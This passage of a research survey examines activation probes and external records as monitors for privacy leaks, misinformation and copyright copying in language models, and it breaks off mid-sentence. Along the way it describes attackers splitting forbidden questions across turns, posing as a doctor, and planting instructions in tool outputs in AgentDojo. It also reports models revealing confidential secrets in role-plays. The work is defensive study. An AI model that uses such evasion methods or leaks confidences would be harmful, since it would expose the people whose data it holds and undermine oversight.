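The transmission principle is the set of terms on which information passes from one party to another. Changing it alone can change whether a disclosure is proper. If the patient has asked the clinic to send the diagnosis to the employer to arrange sick leave, the disclosure in the last column is probably fine. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu say leaving out any of the five parameters makes the analysis inconclusive.

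Whether a disclosure is proper depends on the norms of the setting, which can differ from the wishes of the person concerned. For example, US doctors have to report certain diseases to the authorities. A patient may object, but reporting serves public health, which is one of the purposes of medicine.

A detector like Rakuten's identifies only the type of information. To judge whether a disclosure is improper, a monitor would also need signals for the recipient and the terms under which the information is shared.

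### Do models represent privacy norms?

Wang, Xiong and Shu (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What Is Private Internally?*, looked for such signals in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They wrote 500 pairs of scenarios covering ten types of information. The scenarios in each pair concern the same person and information but differ in the recipient and the terms of sharing. In one pair, a doctor discusses Alex's depression either with a consulting specialist to plan treatment or with friends at a dinner party.

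Each prompt asked the model to evaluate the practice and ended with the words "From a privacy standpoint, this practice is". The researchers recorded the activation at the last word, just before the model would have given its verdict. For each pair i, they subtracted the activation of the improper scenario from that of the proper one:

Δhᵢ = hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻

They then found the direction along which these differences varied most. In early layers, this direction barely separated proper from improper disclosures, with an AUROC of 0.53, but in deeper layers the AUROC rose above 0.90. An ordinary linear probe trained on the labels reached a perfect score at its best layer.

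A harder test used ConfAIde, a privacy benchmark that other researchers wrote. The linear probe, trained only on the 500 pairs, had an AUROC of up to 0.84. The direction of greatest variation scored 0.43, which is worse than guessing, and a combination of three such directions scored 0.77.

Wang and colleagues conclude that no single direction captures privacy norms, but their own probe seems to contradict this. A linear probe also measures position along a single direction, and theirs reached 0.84. The weak result more likely shows that the direction in which the pairs vary most is a poor predictor of whether a disclosure is proper.

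In another experiment, they varied one parameter at a time. They wrote 100 situations and completed each with five recipients: a consulting specialist, a family member, an employer, a stranger and a journalist. They did the same for five types of information and five transmission principles. For each parameter, they found the four directions that best separated its five values, then tested whether those directions also distinguished the values of the other parameters.

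A classifier identified each parameter's values perfectly when it used that parameter's own directions. With another parameter's directions, its accuracy was between 19% and 27%, compared with 20% for guessing. So the models seem to represent the recipient, the type of information and the terms separately. An operator could use this in a monitor by combining a signal for "employer" with one for "diagnosis", as GAVEL's rules combine topics and tasks.

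### What the prompts already state

A simpler explanation for much of this is that the prompts state both the recipient and the terms. A classifier that identifies the recipient only has to detect which of five phrases the prompt contained, and searching the text for "journalist" would work just as well. As for the terms, one of the situations includes the sentence "Jordan has given explicit permission to share this information."

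Wording could also explain the results on the 500 pairs. "Specialist" and "treatment plan" suggest a proper disclosure, while "dinner party" and "casual conversation" suggest an improper one. Wang and colleagues don't report how well a classifier based only on words would do. This control matters because, on the privacy dataset used to study Olmo, even activations from a model with random weights separated violations from harmless prompts almost perfectly.

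The improvement in deeper layers doesn't show whether they hold a judgement about privacy or only a record of the words, because the AUROC would rise in either case. Every prompt ends with the same word, so that word's activation contains little information about the scenario at the very start of the model. Attention then adds information from the earlier words layer by layer.

The ConfAIde result is better evidence that models make a judgement, because ConfAIde's scenarios use different wording. It suggests that models combine the stated recipient and purpose into something like a verdict. But the training prompts explicitly asked for a verdict. A hospital monitor would run while the assistant was writing letters and filling in forms, when nobody had asked it for one. Truth directions, at least, can change a lot depending on whether the prompt asks for an evaluation.

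None of this helps with consent that nobody has mentioned, because the activations can't reflect a patient's signed consent form if no information about it reaches the model. The same is true of an advertising agency's unmentioned licence.

### Models that disclose secrets anyway

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model that represents a norm also follows it, using 200 short role-plays with Llama 3.1 8B. In one, the model plays Cameron, whose colleague Alex has told Cameron about having an eating disorder and asked Cameron to keep it private. Another colleague then asks what is going on with Alex.

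The model improperly disclosed private information in 42.5% of the role-plays. Sharing was the right choice in half of them, so if all the improper disclosures came from the other half, the model disclosed the information in 85% of the cases where it should have withheld it. On 270 ConfAIde scenarios about confidential information, the four models disclosed it in 24% to 39% of cases.

The researchers call this a "privacy awareness gap" between what models represent and what they do. However, their comparison doesn't show that the activations contained a sign of improper disclosure when the model revealed the secret, because the probes with near-perfect scores used prompts that asked for a privacy verdict, while the disclosures occurred in role-plays that didn't. If the activations did contain such a sign, a probe could catch disclosures that the model fails to prevent.

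Steering could have provided stronger evidence that the directions represent privacy norms, but it provided little. Adding the directions for all three parameters to the model's activations cut disclosures in the role-plays from 42.5% to 5% or less. At the same strength, the model's average helpfulness score on ordinary instructions fell from 4.58 out of 5 to 1.00, the lowest possible. A model that has stopped giving useful answers will also disclose fewer secrets, whether or not the directions represent privacy norms.

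*PrivacyPeek* (2026), a study of AI agents that handle private data, found that an explicit privacy marker in the data doesn't reliably prevent leaks. It recommends a separate policy layer that restricts the agent before it writes anything.

### When the context is in a photograph

People rarely describe a situation as fully as these prompts do. *Steering Vision-Language Models for Visual-Contextual Privacy in Location Disclosure* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) studies a case in which the model has to work out the context itself. Someone shows a model a photograph and asks where it was taken. An exact answer is usually harmless for a famous landmark, but for a private home it could help a stalker.

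Human annotators had assigned each photograph one of three levels of permitted disclosure. At the first level, the model should reveal at most a very rough location. At the second, it may name the country or city, and at the third, it may give the exact place. The researchers trained linear probes to predict the level from the activation at the end of the prompt, before the model began its answer.

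The probes identified the right level 54% to 59% of the time on four models. The models' own answers were right only 28% to 47% of the time, so the activations contained information that the models didn't act on. But the probes, unlike the models, had learned from the annotators' labels. After the researchers trained three of the models on such labels too, those models' answers were right 51% to 64% of the time.

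These scores are far below the near-perfect ones for written scenarios. Judging photographs is a different task from judging short texts, and reasonable people may disagree about some of the photographs. Still, the lower scores probably better indicate how well a monitor would work when the context is visible but nobody has described it. Even then, a photograph can't show whether the people who live in the house have agreed to publish their address.

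### Detecting people who want secrets

Another option is to look for attempts to extract private information. Das and Fioretto (2026), in *NeuroFilter*, train probes for this on AI agents that have access to sensitive records. They express the rules as a function of the attribute a and the user's role ρ:

ψ(a, ρ) = 1 if disclosing a to someone in role ρ is appropriate, and 0 otherwise

For example, ψ(diagnosis, doctor) is 1 and ψ(diagnosis, employer) is 0. A conversation counts as an attack if the user seeks an attribute for which ψ is 0. The filter is a linear probe on the last token of each prompt. It can also track how the activations drift over several turns, which helps it catch an attacker who splits a forbidden question into harmless-looking parts.

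Das and Fioretto report high accuracy for the filter and state that it detects intent rather than actual leakage. An attempt therefore counts as an attack even if the agent would not have revealed the secret. This makes the filter the clearest example among privacy monitors of a detector for an intent-like feature.

It also means the filter would miss honest mistakes. If a nurse asks the assistant to send a diagnosis to a specialist but mistypes the address, the diagnosis may reach a stranger even though nobody in the conversation is trying to obtain anything improperly.

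The method also assumes that the agent knows or can infer the user's role. An employer who convincingly claims to be the patient's new doctor would turn a 0 into a 1, much as an agency can falsely claim to have a licence.

The directions that separated attacks from ordinary requests also depended on the setting. A probe trained on medical conversations may therefore not work on banking conversations, and a provider that handles both might need a separate probe for each.

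### Is this really contextual integrity?

According to Shvartzshnaider and Duddu, much of the research on language models uses the vocabulary of contextual integrity without applying the theory. They reviewed nine studies and concluded that none properly identified the relevant norms. Several treated laws as norms, although a legal act, perhaps photographing a stranger on a train, can still violate someone's privacy. Others relied on surveys, which measure people's preferences and may miss what a practice does for society as a whole.

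None of the nine studies took the theory's last step either. When a new practice breaks an existing norm, that step is to assess who gains, who loses, and whether the practice serves the purposes of its setting. A hospital that starts using an AI assistant to pass on diagnoses is arguably breaking such a norm, and it can't work out from old examples of proper disclosure which new disclosures to accept.

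Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object that ConfAIde, one of the nine, uses only three parameters (the information type, an actor and a use) and uses survey answers as ground truth. This weakens the best result from Wang and colleagues, an AUROC of 0.84, because it measures agreement with ConfAIde's labels. Their own 500 pairs have a different weakness, which is that the violations are obvious, such as discussing a patient's depression at a dinner party. A high score on these pairs doesn't show how a monitor would handle disputed cases, such as whether a university should tell parents about a student's breakdown. Tests of truth probes that use settled facts have the same limitation.

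Rephrasing the question or reordering the possible answers can change how a model judges a disclosure. This may also affect the labels and judgements in this field, and none of the nine studies fully checked for it.

These objections matter less for a provider that only wants to enforce a fixed rule, such as "send diagnoses only to the treating doctor". Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept that parts of the framework can be useful for checking compliance, as long as researchers don't claim to be protecting privacy in the theory's sense. A probe that detects a diagnosis and a recipient who isn't a doctor could help enforce that rule, whether or not the rule is morally justified. The provider would still have to choose the rule, and contextual integrity gives good reason to think that a rule based only on data types would be bad.

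### Personal for one holder and not for another

Even recognizing personal data can depend on facts outside the text. EU law defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A name or phone number usually meets this definition, but whether other information does can depend on who holds it.

The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this in *European Data Protection Supervisor v Single Resolution Board* (2025). The Single Resolution Board is the EU agency that deals with failing banks. After it took charge of the Spanish bank Banco Popular in 2017, it invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It passed 1,104 of the comments to the consulting firm Deloitte, with a random code in place of each commenter's name. Only the Board could link the codes to people. Some commenters complained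 that the Board hadn't told them Deloitte would receive their data.

The Court held that the comments were still personal data for the Board, which could identify the authors. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the separation between codes and names nor identify the authors by other means, such as cross-checking the comments against other information. The Court didn't decide whether Deloitte met these conditions. The Board's duty to tell people who would receive their data depended on the Board's own position when it collected the comments, not on Deloitte's. The Court sent the remaining issues back to the lower court.

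The ruling interprets a regulation for EU institutions, but the Court says its definition of personal data is essentially the same as the one in the General Data Protection Regulation, which covers companies. Stalla-Bourdillon (2025), in *Between Nuance and Caution*, warns against reading too much into the ruling, because replacing names with codes doesn't always make data anonymous for the recipient. Somebody has to assess what else the recipient could use to identify people, including publicly available information. She thinks whoever claims that the data are anonymous probably has to show this.

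An activation monitor would have trouble with such a case. The Court also held that a personal opinion necessarily relates to its author, so a comment about compensation can be personal data without containing a name, address, phone number or email address. A detector that uses Rakuten's labels would not flag such a comment.

A model's activations would also be the same whether the Board or Deloitte asked it to summarize a comment, although the comment was personal data for the Board and perhaps not for Deloitte. That difference depends on a table of codes and names that only the Board has, and on what other records Deloitte could search.

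The status of the data can also change later. The Court notes that if a recipient passes coded data to a third party that has reasonable means of identifying the people concerned, the data count as personal for that transfer and for the third party's use of the data. So a monitor at Deloitte that correctly allowed the comments during an internal analysis might need to block the same text from being sent to a former employee of the bank, who could recognize an author from the details.

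## What changes when the monitor is given the missing facts?

A monitor with access to the Single Resolution Board's table of codes and names could identify the commenters, and one with the state's current election calendar could catch the outdated registration deadline. Records like these raise the limit that available information sets on what a monitor can detect. But someone has to compile them and keep them accurate, and the monitor has to find the right one in time.

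### Checking claims against sources

The most direct method is to look things up. A program splits an answer into separate claims, searches for evidence on each one, and has a language model compare the claim with the evidence, none of which requires activations. In an example from *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026), a model states that the Bank of Canada's policy rate is 4.25%, and the system flags the claim because the latest figure it fetches is 5.00%. The same method would work for the registration deadline.

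Supplying the missing facts takes a lot of searching. Obeso and colleagues note that a single sentence can yield tens of claims, each needing several searches and calls to a language model. In *HalluHard* (2026), a benchmark for hallucinations in longer conversations, the search calls for ten responses with about 120 claims cost roughly $0.11, not counting the model that judged the evidence. About a cent per response is very little for one medical answer, but a service with a million responses a day would pay about $11,000 a day for searches alone.

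Checking claims against an authoritative source can also produce false alarms. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) compared medical answers with official guidelines, using four ways of dividing up and searching the text. Each way flagged between 141 and 157 claims, but only 45% to 51% of these were real hallucinations. The rest were flagged because of checker errors, differences between sources, or mismatched versions.

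The source of the facts can itself be incomplete or out of date. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) draws on more than 150 papers to classify failures of systems that answer from retrieved documents. In 12.7% of failures the collection didn't contain the answer, and in 7.4% the documents were out of date. For voting rules, a provider can reduce both problems by searching only the websites of state and local election offices, but someone has to maintain the list of sites.

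### Matching output against known texts

For copyright, the equivalent of a search is an index of texts. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares a response with all 4.6 trillion tokens on which the Allen Institute for AI trained its OLMo model. The comparison is fast because the index lists every position in the training text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. To find the longest match for a phrase, the system finds where the phrase would go in the list and compares it with the entries on either side.

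The system repeats this from every position in the response and discards matches that lie inside longer ones. It then multiplies the overall frequencies of the tokens in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest products, which tend to be long or unusual. For a response of 458 tokens, the average length in the test, it keeps at most 23 matches and retrieves up to ten documents for each. This took 4.46 seconds on average.

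Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the matching document caused the output, or that the output is true. OLMoTrace might find the old registration deadline word for word on a hundred web pages, but that would only confirm that the deadline was in the training data.

The length of a match can mislead too. According to *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), OLMoTrace merges overlapping matches, which can produce a passage that appears nowhere in the training data. If one document contains the first half of a verse, another contains the second half, and the two overlap by a few words, the whole verse may look copied from a single source. A copyright filter should therefore measure matches before merging them.

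Small edits can also hide a copy. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on computer code after renaming the variables. Each new name breaks a long match into short pieces that many programs share, so the true source no longer ranks first. OLMoTrace did better than a fingerprint-based method on fragments of seven tokens, but much worse on fragments longer than 15. The fingerprint method reduces each program to a set of short codes and measures how many codes two programs share, so a few changed names affect the result less.

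The choice of texts to index matters as much as the matching method. If a user pastes in a song released last week, an index of training text would miss it, but an up-to-date index of protected works would find it. The training-text index would also match the Gettysburg Address unless somebody had recorded that it is in the public domain. Neither index shows whether the user has a licence.

### Anchored Decoding

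A provider can compare the model with one that has never been trained on protected works, instead of searching for copies. *Anchored Decoding* (He, Hayase and colleagues, 2026) uses this comparison to limit copying while the main model generates text. The two reference models were trained only on public-domain and openly licensed text. The team trained one of them, the 1.8-billion-parameter TinyComma, on 169.5 billion tokens for this purpose. The other, Comma, has 7 billion parameters. The main models are Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout.

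Before each new token, both models compute a probability for every possible next token. The method measures how far a set of probabilities p is from the reference model's probabilities s, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D(p, s) = Σ p(y)·ln(p(y)/s(y))

Suppose the main model is partway through a protected novel and gives the next word of the original a probability of 95%, while the reference model gives it 5%. If all other words count as a single alternative, the divergence is 2.65. In an ordinary sentence where the two models give a word 60% and 50%, the divergence is 0.02.

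The method then chooses new probabilities that are as close as possible to the main model's, r, without exceeding a divergence budget from the reference model. The solution is a weighted mixture:

p(y) ∝ r(y)^(1/(1+λ)) · s(y)^(λ/(1+λ))

When λ is 0, the result is the same as the main model. As λ grows, it approaches the reference model. In the novel example, a budget of 0.83 gives a λ of 1, and the probability of the original word falls from 95% to 50%. Over ten such words in a row, the chance of reciting all ten would fall from about 60% to about one in a thousand.

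Budget that the model doesn't use on ordinary words carries over to later words. The method also starts with a smaller budget if the prompt looks memorized, meaning that the main model gives some of its tokens a much higher probability than the reference model does. This makes sense because copying in the tests was concentrated at the start of the output.

He and colleagues tested the method on excerpts from 16 novels under US copyright. They measured how much each method reduced the gap in copying between the main model and the reference model, and compared settings that removed at least 75% of that gap. These are the best results for Llama 3.1 70B with TinyComma. Factual accuracy is the share of claims in generated biographies that web searches supported. Another language model rated fluency.

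| Method | Factual accuracy | Fluency, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model alone | 9% | 3.0 |
| Blocking word sequences on a list | 37% | 3.2 |
| Taking common words from the small model (TokenSwap) | 44% | 3.8 |
| Anchored Decoding | 53% | 4.0 |

Telling the models not to output copyrighted material hardly reduced copying. Anchored Decoding made writing about 1.1 times slower and needed 2.6% more computation per token, because the reference model is much smaller than the main one. These figures don't include training a reference model. A second version of the method works with models that split text into different tokens.

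The divergence could also serve as an alarm. He and colleagues let Llama continue 180 prompts from protected novels, 180 requests for biographies, and 180 story prompts posted online after its training ended. Very large divergences were most common for the novels. This result compares averages over many prompts, so it doesn't show how many false alarms a monitor would raise.

Anchored Decoding uses the models' output probabilities, not their activations, but the same comparison could support an activation monitor. The comparison is useful because it depends on an external fact, namely which texts the reference model was trained on. People had to check the licences of those texts, and every comparison uses the result of those checks through the reference model's weights. A memorization probe on Llama alone should give a high score to both the Gettysburg Address and a protected novel. The divergence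 between Llama and the reference model should be smaller for the Gettysburg Address than for the novel, provided that the reference model has also learned the Address.

The comparison still doesn't distinguish between the two advertising agencies. It can also wrongly treat factual recall as copying. A large model can produce many obscure facts that a small one can't, so the method may suppress a correct but rare name. Famous lines from protected books may have entered the reference model's training data through blogs and forums. He and colleagues did not consider protected text that a user supplies in the prompt, and they say that nobody should draw legal conclusions from their work.

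### Licences, consent and identity

A licence registry would supply the fact that separates the agencies. In the earlier calculation, the best detector made 120 errors in 1,000 requests (12%), all among the 400 that didn't mention a licence. Now suppose a registry gives a correct yes or no for 80% of those 400, and coverage is unrelated to the answer. It settles 320 of them. Among the remaining 80, 24 are unlicensed, and the detector still has to pass them:

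lowest error = 24 / 1,000 = 2.4%

The detector now catches 276 of the 300 violations with no false alarms, compared with 180 before.

This depends on the registry recording both which agencies are licensed and which are not. Most registries would probably list only existing licences, so an agency with no entry might still be licensed. If the registry lists 80% of the licences, 56 of the 280 licensed agencies in this group and all 120 unlicensed ones have no entry. The best detector flags all 176, which gives it an error rate of 5.6%. All of its errors are refusals to agencies that have paid for a licence.

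Stale entries in the yes-or-no registry would also add errors. If the registry is wrong in 5% of the 320 cases it covers, that adds 16 errors and raises the total error rate to 4%. An expired licence would cause this kind of error, and so would a licence that covers radio when the agency is making a television advertisement.

A registry is also more reliable than the user's own statements. False claims to have a licence raised the lowest error to 30%. If the provider instead checks every request against a registry with 80% coverage, 200 requests remain unsettled, 60 of them unlicensed, and the error is 6%.

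Consent and identity records could do the same for the diagnosis. A consent form might show that the patient agreed to let the clinic inform the employer, and a staff directory could show whether an e-mail address belongs to the treating doctor. Both need frequent updates, since a patient can withdraw consent and a doctor can leave the practice. Purpose is harder to verify than identity. A real doctor may open a neighbour's file out of curiosity, and only a further record, such as the doctor's appointment list, would suggest that something is wrong.

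### Using a probe to decide what to check

Looking up the facts behind every output is slow, so a provider might use activations to choose which outputs to check. *HARISSA* (Alkiek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses probes in a similar way, to decide which questions need slower, step-by-step reasoning. One probe predicts whether the model will be right before it answers, and another judges the finished answer. The system can also pass doubtful answers to a person. On medical exam questions, a model with 4 billion parameters got 85.7% right in an average of 33 seconds, compared with 86.2% in 81 seconds when it always reasoned step by step. The same probes could trigger a search, but the experiment didn't include one.

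Dado, Carmel and Kurland (2026), in *Predicting the Benefit of Retrieval Augmentation in Open-Domain Question Answering*, tested probes on retrieval itself. Retrieved passages don't always help. In *LLM-Independent Adaptive RAG* (2025), always retrieving raised a Llama model's accuracy on one set of questions from 17.6% to 31.2%, but lowered it on another from 63.6% to 61.0%. Dado and colleagues therefore trained small additions to a model to predict the quality of its answer with and without the passages:

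gain = log(predicted quality with passages / predicted quality without)

The system uses the passages if the predicted gain is above zero. It chose correctly for 57% to 77% of questions, depending on the model, the search method, the dataset and the measure of quality. It used 82% to 95% less computation for writing than a predictor that writes both answers before choosing. But it needs the passages to make its prediction, so the search still runs for every question. The predictors that used only the question and statistics about the document collection were almost useless, though none used activations.

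A system can use a model's uncertainty to decide whether to search for missing facts, but this seems unreliable. In *Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026), the confidence that models expressed predicted with an AUROC of only 0.63 whether retrieval would help. *How You Ask Matters! Adaptive RAG Robustness to Query Variations* (Jang, Sundriyal and colleagues, 2026) tested one system that searches when token probabilities and attention suggest uncertainty, and another in which the model writes its own search requests. Rewording a question without changing its meaning changed the decision to search in up to 55% of cases. With misspelled questions, the systems skipped a search they needed in up to 9.4% of cases. A trained activation probe, which neither system used, might be more stable, but a provider would have to test it on the same kinds of rewording.

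A record can correct an error only if the trigger sends the request for checking. If a probe failed to send one in ten of the 400 unstated requests to the licence registry, the lowest error would rise from 2.4% to about 3.4%.

For the old deadline, the topic would probably be a better trigger for a check than uncertainty, because the model may recall the date with no sign of doubt. GAVEL's elections rule can't distinguish a correct guide to voting from a false one, but a similar rule that also covered short answers could send both to be checked, and a false alarm would only cause an unnecessary lookup. Text classifiers can also select what to check. HaluGate, part of *vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), skips fact-checking for the 40% to 60% of queries that a small classifier labels as not needing it, such as requests for creative writing.

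### Putting the record into the context

The other way to combine records with activations is to give a model the record and then probe the model's activations. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) have a separate model, the observer, process the retrieved passages, the question and the finished answer without generating any text. A linear probe on the observer's middle-layer activations, averaged over the answer's tokens, predicts whether the answer contains anything the passages don't support. If the state's website gives 2 October and the chatbot has written 9 October, the observer's input contains both dates.

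The probe was trained on 15,090 human-labelled answers and tested on 2,700 others, written by six models. Its AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.89 with four observer models of 3 to 14 billion parameters. Asking the same observers directly whether anything was unsupported gave an AUROC of only 0.42 to 0.73. The observers evidently computed something useful that their answers didn't convey, although the probe also had the advantage of training on thousands of labels.

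A classifier that reads the text and doesn't use the observer's activations reached 0.86, and averaging its score with the probe's raised this to 0.92. Because the observer is a separate model, a provider can also check a closed model's answers without access to that model's activations.

The check is fast, taking between 60 and 198 milliseconds, not counting retrieval. But for the two models that wrote unsupported content in only about 10% of their answers, the probe's F1 score at the standard threshold was about 0.40, compared with 0.74 to 0.76 overall. Some of that drop is unavoidable, because false alarms outnumber real errors more easily when errors are rare. It still matters, because chatbots' answers about voting have a similarly low error rate.

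The probe detects whether the passages support the answer, not whether the answer is true. If the retrieved page still has the old deadline, the probe will pass an answer that repeats it and flag one that gives the new date.

There may be little point in reading activations after adding a licence record. If the registry lists no licence, a simple rule can combine that entry with a probe's detection of song lyrics. Activations seem more useful when the record is a long contract or a medical guideline and the monitor has to work out whether a particular clause applies.

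### The privacy cost of checking

A check can disclose the information it is supposed to protect. A clinic that asks an outside service whether a patient has consented to share a diagnosis may have to send the patient's name and reveal that the diagnosis exists. Even a web search for an unusual symptom and a small town could identify someone. Alkiek and colleagues note that European law restricts the transfer of health data outside the EU, and that American lawyers may not put clients' confidential information into an AI tool that learns from it without the client's informed consent. Contracts can cover some outside processing, but small hospitals may lack the staff or money to arrange them.

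Keeping the records on the operator's own computers avoids some of this, but the operator must then maintain a local copy, which can go out of date. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that OLMoTrace, which searches an index of training text, could make copyrighted text and personal information in that text easier to find. Verifying users' identities removes their anonymity, which could discourage someone from asking a chatbot about an abusive partner or an illness.

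### Questions that no record settles

The lyrics calculation counted a missing licence as a violation because every request was for an advertisement. A critic who quotes two lines in a review without a licence may not need one, and no database contains a fair-use ruling on an unpublished review. Using a registry to block every unlicensed use would therefore block the critic too.

Economists disagree about whether a $15 minimum wage would increase unemployment, so records can't settle the question. A retrieval check would find sources for both answers, and its result might depend on which came first in the search results. Records such as a consent form or a staff directory could show who a student's parents are and what the student has signed, but they can't establish whether the university ought to tell the parents about a breakdown. The university would still have to decide what to do if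 the student had signed nothing.

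## How should such a monitor be tested?

A provider that combines an activation monitor with a licence registry needs to know how much each contributes. A benchmark can't show this if its unlicensed requests are also worded differently from its licensed ones. A better test keeps the conversation identical and changes only the external fact.

### Identical conversations

| Conversation | Harmless version | Violation |
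|---|---|---|
| An agency asks for a chorus to use in an advertisement | The agency has a licence | It has none |
| A chatbot gives 9 October as the registration deadline | The state has kept that date | The state has moved it to 2 October |
| An assistant sends a diagnosis to the patient's employer | The patient has signed a consent form | The patient has not |

An activation monitor gives both versions in each row the same score, because the model reads the same tokens. It therefore flags both or neither, and is right about only one. Its accuracy is 50% at every threshold, and its AUROC is 0.5.

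This follows from the information ceiling. In a test made up of such pairs, the chance of a violation is one half for every conversation, so

lowest error = E[min(½, ½)] = ½

Gao's proof means that a larger model or a better probe can't change this.

The test can't rank activation monitors, because they all get the same result, but it can detect leaks. An accuracy above 50% would reveal one, for example if the licensed requests came from a customer portal whose hidden instructions mention the licence. The test also measures how much access to a record helps. Suppose a registry gives a correct yes or no for both agencies in 80% of the pairs. The combined system gets both members of those pairs right and one member of each remaining pair, so its accuracy is 90%. Its pair accuracy, the share of pairs in which it gets both members right, is 80%, compared with zero for a monitor that ignores the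 registry.

The provider also needs a test on ordinary requests, because identical conversations remove useful clues such as the mention of a friend's shop.

### Benchmarks that give the answer away

In FEVER, a popular fact-checking dataset, a system has to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, trained a classifier on the claims alone. It was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer. The people who wrote the false claims had often added phrases like "did not" or "failed to", which the classifier could learn.

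Schuster and his co-authors then wrote new claims and evidence so that every sentence appeared equally often with the label "supports" and the label "refutes". A classifier that reads only the claim can do no better than guess on this set. The accuracy of one leading system, which did read the evidence, fell from 81.8% to 58.7%. A claim can also become false without any change in its wording. Their example is "Halep failed to ever win a Wimbledon title", which was true until the tennis player Simona Halep won in July 2019.

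Misinformation datasets have similar problems. Thibault, Curtis and colleagues (2024) collected 75 of them in *A Guide to Misinformation Detection Data and Evaluation*. In one, nearly all tweets that mention politicians are labelled "false". In some others, the date of a post predicts its label unrealistically well. Experts examined a sample of claims from 29 datasets and found that at least half were impossible to judge without outside evidence. Thibault and colleagues warn that comparing methods on such data may only identify "the best shortcut learner".

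A high score on data like this would be weak evidence that an activation monitor detects misinformation. Wang and colleagues' probes for harmful requests also had near-perfect scores on their original datasets, but they then flagged harmless sentences with the same structure as the harmful requests.

### Datasets that come close

Several datasets keep a request or claim fixed and change the fact that decides the case, but they write that fact into the text. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes one called AuthorizationPairs, which tests whether safeguards for AI agents respect permissions. Each of its 50 scenarios places one operation in four contexts. For example, an agent may issue a refund while its delegation is valid, but not after the delegation is revoked. Two contexts permit the operation and two forbid it, so a system that always allows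 or always blocks fails half of them.

Qwen3Guard, which looks for harmful content, allowed all 80 permitted operations in the test and 72 of the 80 forbidden ones. Two language models instructed to check permissions got all 160 right. A capable model can therefore apply a permission it is given, at least in these scenarios.

The experiment also shows why a test should count the harmless cases a monitor lets through. With one answer format, a smaller model stopped all 80 forbidden operations, but 58 of them only because the system couldn't read its answer. It let through just 10 of the 80 permitted operations.

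VitaminC is the nearest equivalent for facts that change over time. In *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021) paired claims with two versions of a Wikipedia sentence, one from before a factual revision and one from after. A classifier trained on FEVER changed its verdict between the two versions in only 56% of cases.

In *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, Aarnes and Setty (2026) selected 5,227 VitaminC pairs in which only a number in the evidence changes, as a registration deadline might in an election calendar. An 8-billion-parameter model had 91% accuracy and 84% pair accuracy. After training on claims with altered numbers, these fell to 78% and 54%. For example, the model accepted "$24.9 million" as support for "more than $25 million". Training on revised evidence instead raised accuracy to 98% and pair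 accuracy to 97%. A developer who wants a monitor to use an election calendar should probably train it on calendars that change.

*CASE-Bench* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) covers safety judgements in general. It paired each of 450 harmful-looking queries with a safe and an unsafe context, and found that the context strongly affected people's judgements. About 21 people judged each combination, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *CASE-Bench*, and the best of seven models agreed with the majority 89% of the time. Wang and colleagues' 1,500 prompts, which vary one privacy parameter at a time, also state the recipient and the terms.

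Existing tests are less useful for copyright. *Do LLMs Know to Respect Copyright Notice?* (2024) tests models on text that contains a copyright notice and finds that many popular models ignore it. But a song carries the same notice whether or not the user has a licence, so the notice doesn't show whether the user has permission to copy it.

A developer could turn some of these datasets into a fixed-text test by keeping the labels and hiding the evidence that the labels depend on from the monitor. Without the delegation records, the four contexts of an AuthorizationPairs scenario become identical, so every activation monitor classifies two of them correctly.

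### Who supplies the labels?

Annotators who read only the conversation can't tell the two agencies apart either, so their benchmark can't contain a pair like the ones in the table above.

Text-only labels can also make a monitor look perfect. In the earlier example of 1,000 agencies, annotators would probably mark the 180 requests whose senders admit to having no licence and pass the rest. A monitor that reproduced those labels would score 100% on the benchmark while missing 120 of the 300 real violations.

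*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a judge's safety ratings depend on having information about the user. A language model rated the safety of chatbots' health and financial advice on a seven-point scale. It rated the answers 5 ("safe") without information about the user, and rated the same answers about 3 ("somewhat unsafe") when given the profile of a highly vulnerable user. The study was exploratory and didn't check the ratings against human ones, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

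Labels from outside the text avoid this problem but have others. For misinformation, *Construction of Large-Scale Misinformation Labeled Datasets from Social Media Discourse* (2022) describes two common ways to get labels. Some researchers use fact-checkers' verdicts, but fact-checkers tend to choose popular claims, so local election rules may hardly appear. Others label a post by the credibility of its source, which mislabels some individual posts. For example, an article that gives last year's deadline would be labeled true if it came from a reliable newspaper.

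For permissions and privacy, the labels can come from a more formal authority. The second part of AuthorizationPairs takes its labels for 1,594 requests from the software that enforces the access rules. *PrivaCI-Bench* uses real court cases, so its labels come from court rulings, as *Privacy Conductor* (2026) notes.

Outside labels can also penalize a monitor for missing something that isn't in the text. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (2026) compares one dataset's original labels for personal data with a new set. In five categories, 59% to 86% of the positive examples had the label only in the original set. These texts almost never contained words that name the category, such as "passport". A low score on such examples may reflect missing information rather than a weak probe.

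Each label should therefore include its source and date, so that others can tell what the monitor could have detected. For licences, a developer can avoid most of the research by inventing records for the test. If the developer also chooses at random which of two identical requests has a licence, the wording will contain no clue.

### From a good AUROC to a usable alarm

Even with correct labels, a high AUROC doesn't guarantee that a monitor will catch violations at a threshold that keeps false alarms manageable for its operator. In experiments published in October 2026, Gao tested monitors on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an AI agent uses tools and an attacker has planted instructions in the tools' outputs. The monitors read the agent's activations just after it received a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would obey. Each case consisted of up to ten attempts at the same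 task.

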